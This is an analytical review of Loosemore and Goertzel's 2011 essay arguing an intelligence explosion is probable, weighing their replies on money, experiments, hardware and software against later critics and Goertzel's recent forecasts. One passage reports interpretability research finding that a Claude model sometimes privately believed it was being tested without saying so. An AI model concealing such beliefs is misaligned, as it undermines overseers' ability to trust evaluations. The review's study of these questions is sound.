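# Loosemore and Goertzel's "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" (2011) in hindsight

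## The essay, its origin and what it claimed

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In March 2011 two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, defended it in a short essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They argued that once a machine can do AI research as well as the best humans, none of the obstacles sceptics usually name is likely to keep machine intelligence from rising a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

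Loosemore and Goertzel both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Goertzel, by his own account, chaired the AI software company Novamente, founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog in 2008 and organised an AGI conference series. Loosemore, at Wells College in New York State, held that minds are complex systems whose behaviour a designer cannot simply work out in advance, and he had criticised Goertzel's designs for that reason. They left their own designs out of the essay and argued from general considerations, which they expected to be less controversial.

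### Good's argument

Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence lay far behind. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make. Loosemore and Goertzel end their quotation there, but the fuller version in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, excerpted on Bookmate, includes Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

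Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The loop can work without producing an explosion. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 percent better, the second adds 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation improves on the one before, but the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and on whether the work runs into diminishing returns, where each further improvement needs more research effort than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified these returns on reinvested thinking as the key issue in Good's thesis.

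Loosemore and Goertzel also start with a less capable machine than Good's, which already surpasses every human designer. Theirs only has to match the best human designers, who improve AI at the pace of ordinary research. They therefore need another reason why the machine would improve AI faster than its human colleagues, and they look for it mainly in faster hardware and the ease of copying a trained machine.

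### Sandberg's question

The essay arose from an argument about how fast machine intelligence would grow. In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* brought philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to Oxford. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two of the institute's researchers, polled the participants and reported 35 replies in their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). The median respondent put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked who would build it and whether the results would be good or bad, but not how fast intelligence would grow once machines had reached the human level.

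Sandberg raised that question three days after the poll, on 19 January, in a post to the Extropy email list, a discussion group for futurists. The confidence of the people at the workshop had struck him, because it ran in opposite directions. Some expected recursive self-improvement to be fast compared with the time a society needs to adapt, so that the first project to get there would take everything. Others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. Sandberg wanted to know what chiefly limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and he listed seven candidates:

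1. the economic growth rate
2. the availability of investment
3. the gathering of empirical information, through experiments and interaction with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the hardware that an AI needs, compared with the hardware available
6. bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass within or between machines in a given time
7. lightspeed lags, the delays that arise because no signal travels faster than light

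He noted that people could suggest many more, and asked which of them limit the most and how anyone could find out.

Sandberg had asked how fast an intelligence explosion would happen, but Loosemore and Goertzel took the list as a case against it happening at all, and thanked him for making a "clear refutation" of that case so easy. A bottleneck can slow a process tenfold without stopping it, as they allow for scarce hardware, so showing that the process continues does not answer Sandberg's question. Much of the later disagreement over the essay depends on this shift from "how fast" to "whether".

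### From web essay to book chapter

The essay first appeared in H+ Magazine, published by the futurist nonprofit Humanity+, of which Goertzel was vice chairman. Its web address there, preserved in a link post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, includes the date 7 March 2011. On 22 March the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted the text under Loosemore's name alone, although it is worded throughout as the work of two authors. A revised version became a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), an academic collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues and published by Springer. The editors printed a reply by the futurist Peter Bishop directly after it.

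Loosemore and Goertzel toned the essay down for the book. They changed "clear refutation" to "clear counterargument". They also cut a section on whether human-level intelligence might need quantum computing, an objection that Sandberg had not raised, and the closing assurance that the explosion is "very probably coming". The body of the argument stayed almost word for word the same. In the abstract they supplied for the chapter, however, they went further than in either the web essay or the chapter itself, predicting the "relatively rapid" creation of ever more intelligent systems and the "rapid emergence" of dramatically superhuman ones.

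### What the authors claim

Loosemore and Goertzel make a conditional claim. They assume that somebody has built what they call a self-understanding, human-level AGI, and they argue only about what happens next. They cite a survey in which most of the AGI researchers surveyed expected such a machine by the middle of the century, but they set aside whether and when one would be built.

An AGI that could do the work of a general household servant would not meet the condition. The machine must understand its own design and be able to think analytically and imaginatively about improving intelligent systems. Until such a machine exists, Loosemore and Goertzel write, there is "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought still determine the pace of progress. They count the explosion as starting when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work" at an AGI research laboratory.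 Their claim does not cover any earlier acceleration, including any that comes from weaker AI systems helping to build their successors.

Loosemore and Goertzel treat the intelligence explosion as complete when AI reaches somewhere between 100H and 1,000H, where H is their informal unit for human-level intelligence and 1,000H is a thousand times that. They do not deny that the rise might continue, but they think nobody can yet say anything sensible about a millionfold increase. They illustrate 1,000H with an AI scientist who goes from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, assuming that the whole factor of 1,000 is speed. A day at that speed holds about 2.7 years of human thinking time. Einstein took nearly nine years from leaving school to reach special relativity, so the AI would have to get there with less thinking time than he did, as well as think faster.

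What H measures is less clear, because Loosemore and Goertzel decline to define intelligence precisely. They say that no existing measure is exact, objective and extensible beyond the human range. For the book they added an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that the case for an explosion doesn't need an agreed measure of general intelligence, only some quantity that correlates with practical ability and that greater ability can increase further.

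That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a definition before the discussion starts, but it does not justify using several measures as though they were one, as Loosemore and Goertzel do. In their summary, the explosion is an increase of two or three orders of magnitude in the speed of thought, "and perhaps also" in its depth. Elsewhere it is a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in the rate of discovery, and in another passage it is something that could produce machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches.

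A mind can think faster without thinking better. A mouse brain running a thousand times faster still could not do physics, and a human-level mind running a thousand times faster might not make discoveries a thousand times faster if it had to wait for experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish two routes to greater intelligence, clock speed (running the same thinking faster) and depth of thought (thinking in a better way). They consider clock speed the more mundane and reliable route, and rely on it whenever depth looks doubtful. So the claim they defend best is about very fast minds of roughly human quality, and the comparison with mice goes well beyond it.

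### Fifty years or twenty months

Loosemore and Goertzel define where an intelligence explosion starts and finishes, but not how long it must take. They write that even a century-long climb to 1,000H would count as "an explosion of sorts", because machines that create more powerful machines would be new. A thousandfold rise over a century is growth of about 7 percent a year, which China's economy exceeded for three decades. Most other writers include speed in the definition. Eden and colleagues, introducing the book, describe each generation of machines as "appearing faster than its predecessor", and Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, reserves the term for feedback loops that make AI progress very fast.

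This openness allows for very different speeds. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that the first AGI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed an expensive supercomputer and its owners moved slowly, or two months if it ran on ordinary hardware and open-source software. A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), so it would take 50 years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one.

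Loosemore and Goertzel give a time only for the first doubling, and later ones may not take equally long. The intervals will shrink if each success makes the next easier, or lengthen if returns diminish. The total time depends strongly on how the intervals change.

| First doubling | Later doublings | Time from 1H to about 1,000H |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | Five years each | 50 years |
| Five years | Each takes half as long as the one before | Just under 10 years |
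| Two months | Two months each | 20 months |
| Two months | Each takes twice as long as the one before | About 170 years |

A machine that doubles its intelligence in its first two months can thus reach a given level more than a century later than one that takes five years to double. The first doubling alone would give an observer little idea of which case had begun.

Loosemore and Goertzel grant that the difference between five years and two months would matter a great deal to the people living through it, since governments and companies would have far more time to adapt in the slow case, but they call it a "fairly minor" difference in the underlying processes. That is defensible if the only question is whether the same feedback loop is at work. For most people who worry about the subject, though, takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from human-level to far superhuman) matters more than the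 underlying process, because it affects whether anyone could correct a mistake in time and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

The best-known dispute about an intelligence explosion began in late 2008, two years before the essay appeared. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), about whether AI systems could improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson opened by testing the idea against the case of Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team devoted to doing that. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It came nowhere near taking over the world, and by the early 1970s it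 had lost most of its funding. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that what matters is recursion, meaning how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to the same process. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI that rewrites its own thinking improves the thing that does the improving. Loosemore and Goertzel do not address this disagreement about how tight the loop is. They do reject the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, in which a lone inventor builds the first AGI in secret, but that concerns who gets to AGI first. Both of the futures that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over could satisfy the essay's definition of an explosion.

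### Uncertainty and confidence

Before discussing Sandberg's list, Loosemore and Goertzel warn that an intelligence explosion involves too many interacting factors for any reliable conclusion. They write that the smallest and least expected factor might determine its pace or trigger it. They speak of "irreducible uncertainty" and advise against conclusions that seem too firm. At the end of the same essay, however, they conclude that the step from a self-understanding, human-level AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". The version revised for the book includes the same sentence.

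The two passages can be only partly reconciled, by taking the uncertainty to be about the route and timing and the confidence to be about the outcome. It is easy to be fairly confident about the outcome when the rise in intelligence may take a century and the level reached has no precise measure. But the warning also casts doubt on the outcome. If a factor that nobody has thought of may turn out to be the bottleneck, then answering the seven that Sandberg thought of cannot remove serious doubt, and Sandberg himself had said there were more. Loosemore and Goertzel can fairly say that they found no good reason to expect the explosion to fail. To call it probable, they also need a positive reason to expect the loop to keep producing gains all the way to 100H, and that has to come from what they say about hardware speed, copying and the supply of research talent.

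## The authors' case: seven objections and their replies

Loosemore and Goertzel address Sandberg's possible bottlenecks in roughly his order. They merge economic growth and investment into one objection and add quantum computing at the end, which makes seven. For each, they ask whether it could keep a human-level AGI from reaching 100H or 1,000H.

### Money

Another objection is that a stagnant economy or a lack of willing investors might leave AGI research short of money. Loosemore and Goertzel think this reverses cause and effect, because a machine that could do a top researcher's job would change the economy so much that the earlier growth rate would hardly matter. Japan's economy was stagnant when they wrote, but they have no doubt that its government and companies would pay to develop a powerful AGI once somebody had demonstrated one. Rivalry between countries would also encourage investment,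 and governments might pursue AGI as the United States had pursued the Apollo moon landings. An AGI that understood its own code could also improve other people's code, so software firms, financial traders and armed forces would want it, and their money would indirectly fund further research.

This reply only covers what happens once an AGI exists or is close. In 2011 AGI research attracted little money, partly because earlier researchers had promised too much. Without a convincing prototype, funders might never see a reason to pay for building one. Loosemore and Goertzel called this a "permanent winter" and, while admitting their bias as AGI researchers, thought it too unstable to last. They expected an investment boom like the internet's in the late 1990s, and they expected the necessary investment to keep shrinking as computers, programming languages and neuroscience improved.

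Loosemore and Goertzel were right about the spending boom. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Some of that pays for things other than AI, but the total is more than twice what the whole Apollo programme cost over more than a decade, roughly $300 billion in today's money.

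Funding came later than Goertzel had wanted. In a 2026 podcast debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira reminded him that in 2007 he had thought AGI possible within ten years. Goertzel replied that he had called his talks of that period "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". In his view, the people who controlled the resources did not really try until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 startled them into it.

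Companies have led the spending so far, whereas the essay gave governments a large part, and spending at the frontier has grown rather than shrunk. The boom also began before human-level AGI, which was supposed to guarantee it and which Goertzel still expects in about 2029. So nobody has yet tested the essay's stronger claim, that the investment climate would "quickly become irrelevant" once AGI was being developed in earnest. For now, the investment climate still matters. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, five technology giants were set to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The spending was reducing their cash flow, and fears about it helped to cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, a share index dominated by technology companies.

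### Slow experiments

An AGI trying to improve itself has to test its ideas, and some tests take a fixed time however clever the tester. Loosemore and Goertzel compare this with pregnancy, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Their other example is awkward for their case, because it involves what they think would probably be an AGI's quickest way to become more intelligent. To move to faster hardware, the AGI would have to set up a hardware laboratory and run experiments, some of them slow.

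Loosemore and Goertzel first answer that nobody can tell in advance which experiments are inherently slow. Someone studying how to make chips may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a more intelligent experimenter might get the same information from a few quick tests at a tiny scale. They hope that nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) will speed up many other processes, and that AGI and nanotechnology will advance each other. They add that known physics sets no limit on the speed of experiments anywhere near current practice. Slow experiments may therefore have fast substitutes, but these arguments don't establish how many do.

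Loosemore and Goertzel put more trust in an argument from coincidence. Good scientists are scarce and expensive, and laboratories would get more done with more of them. If experiments were also running as fast as nature allows, science would have reached two separate limits at once, which they find hard to believe. If the number of scientists doubled, they argue, some newcomers would surely invent faster ways to experiment. They point out that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, not about nature being too slow.

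### Software and hardware

One objection is that an AGI might understand its own software and still find it too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that it could "leave the software alone and develop faster hardware". They say that running the same program a thousand times faster would be enough for a significant explosion. They also expect the AGI to improve its software, and to do so better than human programmers. It could connect its thinking directly to programming tools, including formal verification systems, which check mathematically that a program meets its specification. But they say this point is not "100% critical", because faster hardware alone would be enough.

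Software complexity might also stop anyone from building the first AGI, but that falls outside the essay's conditional claim.

Another objection is that hardware might run short. If the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, its owners could perhaps build hundreds more with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. That would limit the number of copies of the AGI, and Loosemore and Goertzel regard copying as one of the most important mechanisms of an explosion. They accept that progress would be slower at first, but argue that the explosion would still follow. As hardware got cheaper, more copies would run, and those copies would help design better AGIs and faster hardware. If the first AGI needs only modest hardware, the explosion would start at full speed.

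### Bandwidth, the speed of light and quantum computing

Limits on bandwidth could arise between AGIs or inside one. Loosemore and Goertzel see little danger between AGIs, because a research programme splits into many parts that different workers can pursue separately. A serious shortage would leave AGIs idle, waiting for a free channel to talk to one another. The authors think this very unlikely because there are so many aspects of intelligence to improve.

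Loosemore and Goertzel take the bandwidth limit inside a single machine more seriously. A mind might need to connect every item in its working memory to every other item. Ten items need 45 links, but a thousand need 499,500, so working memory could become very hard to enlarge. They concede that this might restrict an AGI's depth of thought, but reply that it could still think faster. Neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so a machine with a brain-like design could run much faster before bandwidth held it back.

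Loosemore and Goertzel give much the same answer to the objection about the speed of light. Brains use fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates because evolution had no silicon or copper, and they call a thousandfold speedup from electronic signalling a conservative estimate. Lightspeed delays could prevent that speedup only if brains were already close to both the limit of their biological materials and the limit set by the speed of light. They say this would be odd unless evolution had also produced silicon brains and selected between the two kinds.

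Some simple figures make a stronger case for this reply than the authors do. In a machine that exchanges signals a thousand times as often as a brain, each signal has a microsecond to arrive. Light covers about 300 metres in that time, so the machine could be as big as a warehouse. The fastest nerve impulses travel at about 120 metres a second, more than two million times slower than light, so brains are far below the limit set by the speed of light.

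The last objection is that human-level intelligence may need a quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines can. Loosemore and Goertzel see no evidence that the brain works this way. Even if it does, they argue, there may be other ways to get the same results, and if not, the explosion would only have to wait for quantum hardware, which many laboratories are already trying to build. They dismiss as speculation Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's idea that the mind depends on undiscovered physics of quantum gravity. The objection hardly belongs in the essay, because Loosemore and Goertzel assume throughout that a human-level AGI exists, which means somebody has already found whatever kind of computing it needs.

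### Speed, copying and coincidence

Loosemore and Goertzel fall back on speed in their replies about software, bandwidth and lightspeed. The argument is attractive because it requires no new understanding of how thinking works.

The comparison with neurons is weaker support for a thousandfold speedup than it seems. It applies to a machine whose parts signal as slowly as the brain's, which is the kind Loosemore and Goertzel describe. But the first AGI will presumably run on ordinary electronic chips, which already switch billions of times a second. If it still thinks no faster than a person, that is because it needs a great many steps of computation to do what a brain does in a few, which offsets the chips' speed. To think a thousand times faster, it would need either more efficient software or hardware far better than the best of its day. Loosemore and Goertzel counted on hardware, but by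 2011 the clock speeds of individual processors had hardly risen for about six years. Chipmakers were mainly putting more processors side by side, which speeds up a single mind only if its thinking can be divided among them.

Extra processors would, however, allow an AGI to be copied. A human expert needs decades of education and practice, and each generation has to start again. Once one AGI has become an expert, its owners can run as many copies as their hardware allows, creating what the essay calls an "instant community of collaborating experts". This is the essay's best reason to think that a machine no better than the best human designers would still speed up AI research. But copying adds researchers without making any of them cleverer, and a thousand competent physicists can't necessarily do what one Einstein could. Copying alone could therefore produce much more research at 1H without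 producing a mind at 1,000H.

Loosemore and Goertzel need the argument from coincidence to show that all this extra thinking would be useful. If a shortage of scientists holds research back, then copying and speeding up artificial ones should help. That is persuasive for the next few doublings of the workforce, but they need gains of a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Suppose that a project spends nine-tenths of its time on thinking and one-tenth on waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. A thousandfold gain is possible only if waiting takes up no more than a thousandth of the original time, or if cleverer experiments shorten the waiting almost as much as faster thought shortens the rest. Loosemore and Goertzel believe the limits lie "further up the road, out of sight", but they admit that they have no solid basis for guessing where.

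### What the replies depend on

The replies depend on one another. Loosemore and Goertzel answer the objections about software and bandwidth by appealing to faster hardware, but they also give hardware development as an example of research that slow experiments might delay. Their replies on software, bandwidth and the speed of light are therefore only as strong as their reply on experiments, which rests mainly on the argument from coincidence. Their reply on scarce hardware has the same weakness because it relies on AGIs to speed up chip production.

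Having two routes makes the case more robust, because an explosion would be prevented only if software were hard to improve and hardware stayed slow to develop. But Loosemore and Goertzel give the software route only a few sentences and say they can do without it, so in practice their case depends mostly on hardware.

The difficulty returns in their conclusion, where they write that an AGI at 1,000H might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year, assuming that the speed of physical experiments "did not become a significant factor". That assumption is the point in dispute in the objection about slow experiments.

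Even if every reply succeeds, the essay has no model of how much a given amount of research improves the next AGI. Yudkowsky had sketched a simple one in a 1996 online essay, which Goertzel (2015) quotes in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling after machines reach the human level then takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Ten doublings, which make computers about a thousand times faster, take just under four years.

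If half of the original two years consists of experiments that nobody can speed up, every doubling takes at least a year, and ten doublings take about 12 years instead of four. The model is crude, and Goertzel notes that Yudkowsky had since repudiated parts of the 1996 essay. But the model turns a claim about rapid improvement into figures that a critic can check, including the years that slow experiments add.

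### Goertzel's later views

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) criticizes predictions that superintelligent machines would do terrible things in pursuit of badly specified goals, and does not return to the question of speed. Goertzel returned to that question, and his forecasts became more definite.

In his 2015 review, Goertzel considered the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 and a technological singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence, in 2045. Goertzel thought the gap would be significantly shorter than 16 years. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"* (2024), he argued that superintelligence could follow human-level AGI within a few years.

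In the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), the interviewer asked Goertzel whether the physical world, and the need to make enough chips in particular, would slow the transition. According to the transcript on Zencastr, Goertzel said no, because he expected an AGI to make itself far more efficient by rewriting its software, without new hardware or more data. Present-day AI programs run on many layers of other software, which exist partly for historical reasons and partly so that people can understand them, and an AGI could rebuild the whole stack. It could also design new chips, but those would take longer.

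Goertzel gave his most specific forecast in his debate with Shapira on *Doom Debates!*, which Play Podcasts lists under 19 May 2026. He expected AI to become significantly superhuman within six to 12 months of reaching the human level. He thought software changes alone should make an AGI 10 to 100 times more efficient in its use of existing hardware, and better chips might add roughly another hundredfold a year or two later. If the software gains all came within six to 12 months, efficiency would double every one to four months, which is close to the faster of the two rates in the 2011 essay. But greater efficiency is not the same as greater intelligence. A hundredfold gain would let the same machines run one AGI a hundred times faster, or a hundred copies at the old speed, and it amounts to 100H only if extra speed counts in full.

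Goertzel told Shapira that the process would take months instead of a week only because the AGI might be wary of radical changes to its own machinery, as he would be about upgrading his own brain. He also worried that an arms race, for example between an American and a Chinese AGI, would push each side to try to modify its system faster than the other. In the 2025 interview he had said it was almost guaranteed that several parties would reach human-level AGI at about the same time, so by his own account the AGI's caution may not slow the process.

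The forecast also reverses the order of events in the 2011 essay. Loosemore and Goertzel thought faster hardware was the most likely first step and treated better software as a bonus. Goertzel now expects software to improve first and chips second, so the explosion could begin without waiting for a chip laboratory. He argues that language models are already skilled at mathematics, programming and engineering, and that existing software is inefficient. Both are reasons to expect some improvement, but he gives no measurement or calculation to support the figure of ten to a hundred times. If the software gains are small, the explosion he describes would have to wait for better chips, and for the experiments and factories needed to make them.

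## The critics' case: hidden assumptions, slow experiments and harder ideas

Few people answered Loosemore and Goertzel directly. Peter Bishop's reply in the Springer volume is short, and so is the discussion under the LessWrong link post. The blogger Peter McCluskey reviewed the whole book in August 2013 and found their chapter its most interesting. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad quoted them once, taking their target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level as typical of the view he was attacking, but he mostly criticized David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. In his long 2013 report on the subject, Yudkowsky referred readers who wanted an overview to a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon and to Chalmers's work, not to this essay. Even so, the critics found real weaknesses in the essay, including some they had noticed in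 other people's versions of the argument.

### An AGI that nobody understands

Bishop left the technical details to others and looked for assumptions that have plausible alternatives. He soon found one. Loosemore and Goertzel say that an "absolute prerequisite" for an explosion is that an AGI be smart enough to understand its own design. They think every AGI will meet this condition in principle, because an AGI has the full range of human intellectual abilities and some humans will by then understand how AGIs work.

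Bishop replied that people might build an AGI without understanding it, and that the AGI might not understand itself either, just as humans are intelligent without knowing how their own minds work. His example was a neural network, which learns by adjusting many numerical connections instead of following rules written by a programmer. He thought it "literally impossible" to understand why such a network makes the judgments it does.

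Neural networks did become the main route to powerful AI, and their makers do not fully understand them, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has admitted. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for a complete account of the mechanisms inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

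"Literally impossible" was still too strong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction fails if the description leaves out too much. During safety checks on one of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions helped to show that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further, estimating from preliminary checks of one language model that about 90 percent of its units each have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each unit responds to does not yet explain how billions of connections produce an answer.

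Bishop was largely right that builders need not understand what they build, but he was wrong if he thought this would stop machines from improving AI. Claude now writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), although neither Claude nor its makers can fully explain how Claude works. To improve a neural network, a researcher changes the training data, the training method or the network's general layout, and then measures whether the new version does better. Engineers can do this because they understand how the network is built and trained, even though they don't understand everything that training produces. That understanding is enough to meet Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite if it is read loosely. If it is read strictly, it requires more than AI research seems to need, and the feedback loop could begin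 before any machine met it.

Bishop also questioned the idea of a single first AGI, because he thought teams of AGIs were more likely. This objection barely weakens Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, since they expect the first AGI's owners to copy it into a team. His complaint about speed is more serious. He agreed that intelligent machines would probably go on to create others, but he saw no basis for calling the process explosive when Loosemore and Goertzel would not say how fast an explosion has to be. He was right that the essay sets no minimum speed. He also pointed out that humanity is the only presumed case of one intelligence creating another, and that it took some 50,000 years. That figure is weak evidence about the next step, since for nearly all of that time nobody had a computer or was trying to build a mind.

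### Slow experiments

An AGI that did not understand its own workings would have to improve itself by trial and error, so it would depend heavily on experiments. One commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that faster thinking would help much with these. A fast thinker could read the existing literature sooner, but new data come from the real world, and many discoveries also need luck. Loosemore and Goertzel had suggested that nanotechnology and clever experiments on a tiny scale would save time. The commenter pointed out that the AGI would first have to invent these techniques without their help. Human researchers could then use them too, reducing the AGI's advantage.

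How much this matters depends on the field. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can attempt a problem, check automatically whether it succeeded and learn from the result. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that much recent progress has come from this method, and that AI agents can also test changes to AI systems quickly. They expect advances in biology to rely more on slower and costlier feedback from the physical world. Chip manufacturing also needs such feedback, because engineers have to try a new process on real silicon. The commenter's objection is therefore weak against improvements in software, which Loosemore and Goertzel said they could do without, but much stronger against the faster hardware they relied on.

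Loosemore and Goertzel's main defence on experiments was that a shortage of scientists and the speed of experiments were unlikely to limit research at the same time by coincidence. McCluskey replied that the two limits are not independent, because laboratories choose how to divide their money between scientists and experiments.

Suppose a laboratory can spend each $100,000 on either another researcher or faster equipment. Another researcher would shorten its project by one month. The best equipment upgrade would shorten it by three months, the next-best by two, and the one after that by only one. A sensible manager buys the first two upgrades, after which researchers and equipment are equally good value. The manager then spends some money on each and would still like more of both. Good budgeting therefore leaves the laboratory with both too few scientists and slow experiments.

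Now suppose that AGIs make researchers almost free. The laboratory can put thousands of them to work, but the next equipment upgrade still costs $100,000 and saves a month at most. Loosemore and Goertzel would answer that some of the new researchers will find cheaper upgrades. But the state of today's laboratories doesn't show how long that would continue, because a manager would balance the budget the same way whether cheap upgrades were plentiful or nearly used up.

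McCluskey accepted that it would be surprising if experiments had reached a limit set by physics, but an experiment can become too expensive to speed up long before it reaches that limit. He was also unimpressed by the observation that companies complain about staff costs and not about nature being slow, since complaining about nature does not make it faster. He suggested the stock market as an example of slow data, where a new test of an important pattern can take a generation.

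He expected slow experiments to be an important obstacle to the explosion within days or weeks that some people predicted, but he did not think they would make a thousandfold rise over a century difficult. Since Loosemore and Goertzel accept a timescale of a century, his criticism removes one of their best arguments but does not refute their official conclusion.

### Harder ideas and the fallback on speed

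Loosemore and Goertzel responded to the problem of complicated software by suggesting that an AGI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware. The person who posted the essay on LessWrong thought this answer was much too quick, because designing hardware also involves difficult computation. Laying out a circuit, for example, can involve the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points. Nobody knows a method that always solves such problems exactly in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If each extra component doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more components in the same time. Each generation of chips might then be less help in designing the next.

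The best reply is that engineers rarely need a perfect answer. For the travelling salesman problem, quick methods usually find routes within a few percent of the shortest, and real problems are often easier than the worst case. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip-making, and proved that no shorter one exists. Chip designers have faced problems of this kind for decades, and chips have still improved enormously. The LessWrong poster had also come to think the barrier was less serious than it first seemed, but still wanted a fuller answer than "build faster hardware".

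Thorstad's more general reason to expect shrinking gains is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad thinks AGIs would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them. Even a small decline in research productivity (progress per unit of effort) becomes large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

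Computer hardware is one of Thorstad's main examples. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by putting in vastly more money and labour. This is especially awkward for Loosemore and Goertzel, because an AGI that turned to hardware when its software became too hard to improve would be moving to a field where progress has been getting harder for decades.

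Moore's law also describes the number of transistors on a chip, whereas the fallback depends on hardware speed. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that increases in hardware speed of up to a thousandfold were "already expected", even without many AGIs to help. The clock speed of individual processors has risen far less than that. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in late 2004, and its Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, reaches 6.2 billion in short bursts. That is about 1.6 times as fast after nearly 20 years, and at the same rate a thousandfold rise would take about 270 years. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI, runs at only about 2 billion. Heat is the main reason clock speeds have risen so little, because faster switching takes more power and an overheated chip fails.

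Chips have kept improving by doing more work in each cycle, but how much a single mind gains from that depends on its software. Loosemore and Goertzel turned to hardware so that their argument would not depend on software.

Thorstad gives four other reasons for doubt:

- **The burden of proof.** Very fast growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 had it becoming infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.
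- **Bottlenecks.** Mines, factories and power supplies all take time to build, and a single process that resists speeding up can hold back the rest.
- **Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so there is not much room to shrink them further.
- **Weak returns from computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in performance.

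That last case depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when ratings rise steadily, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad can still ask which scale measures intelligence. He points out that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Loosemore and Goertzel have the same problem because they don't define their unit H.

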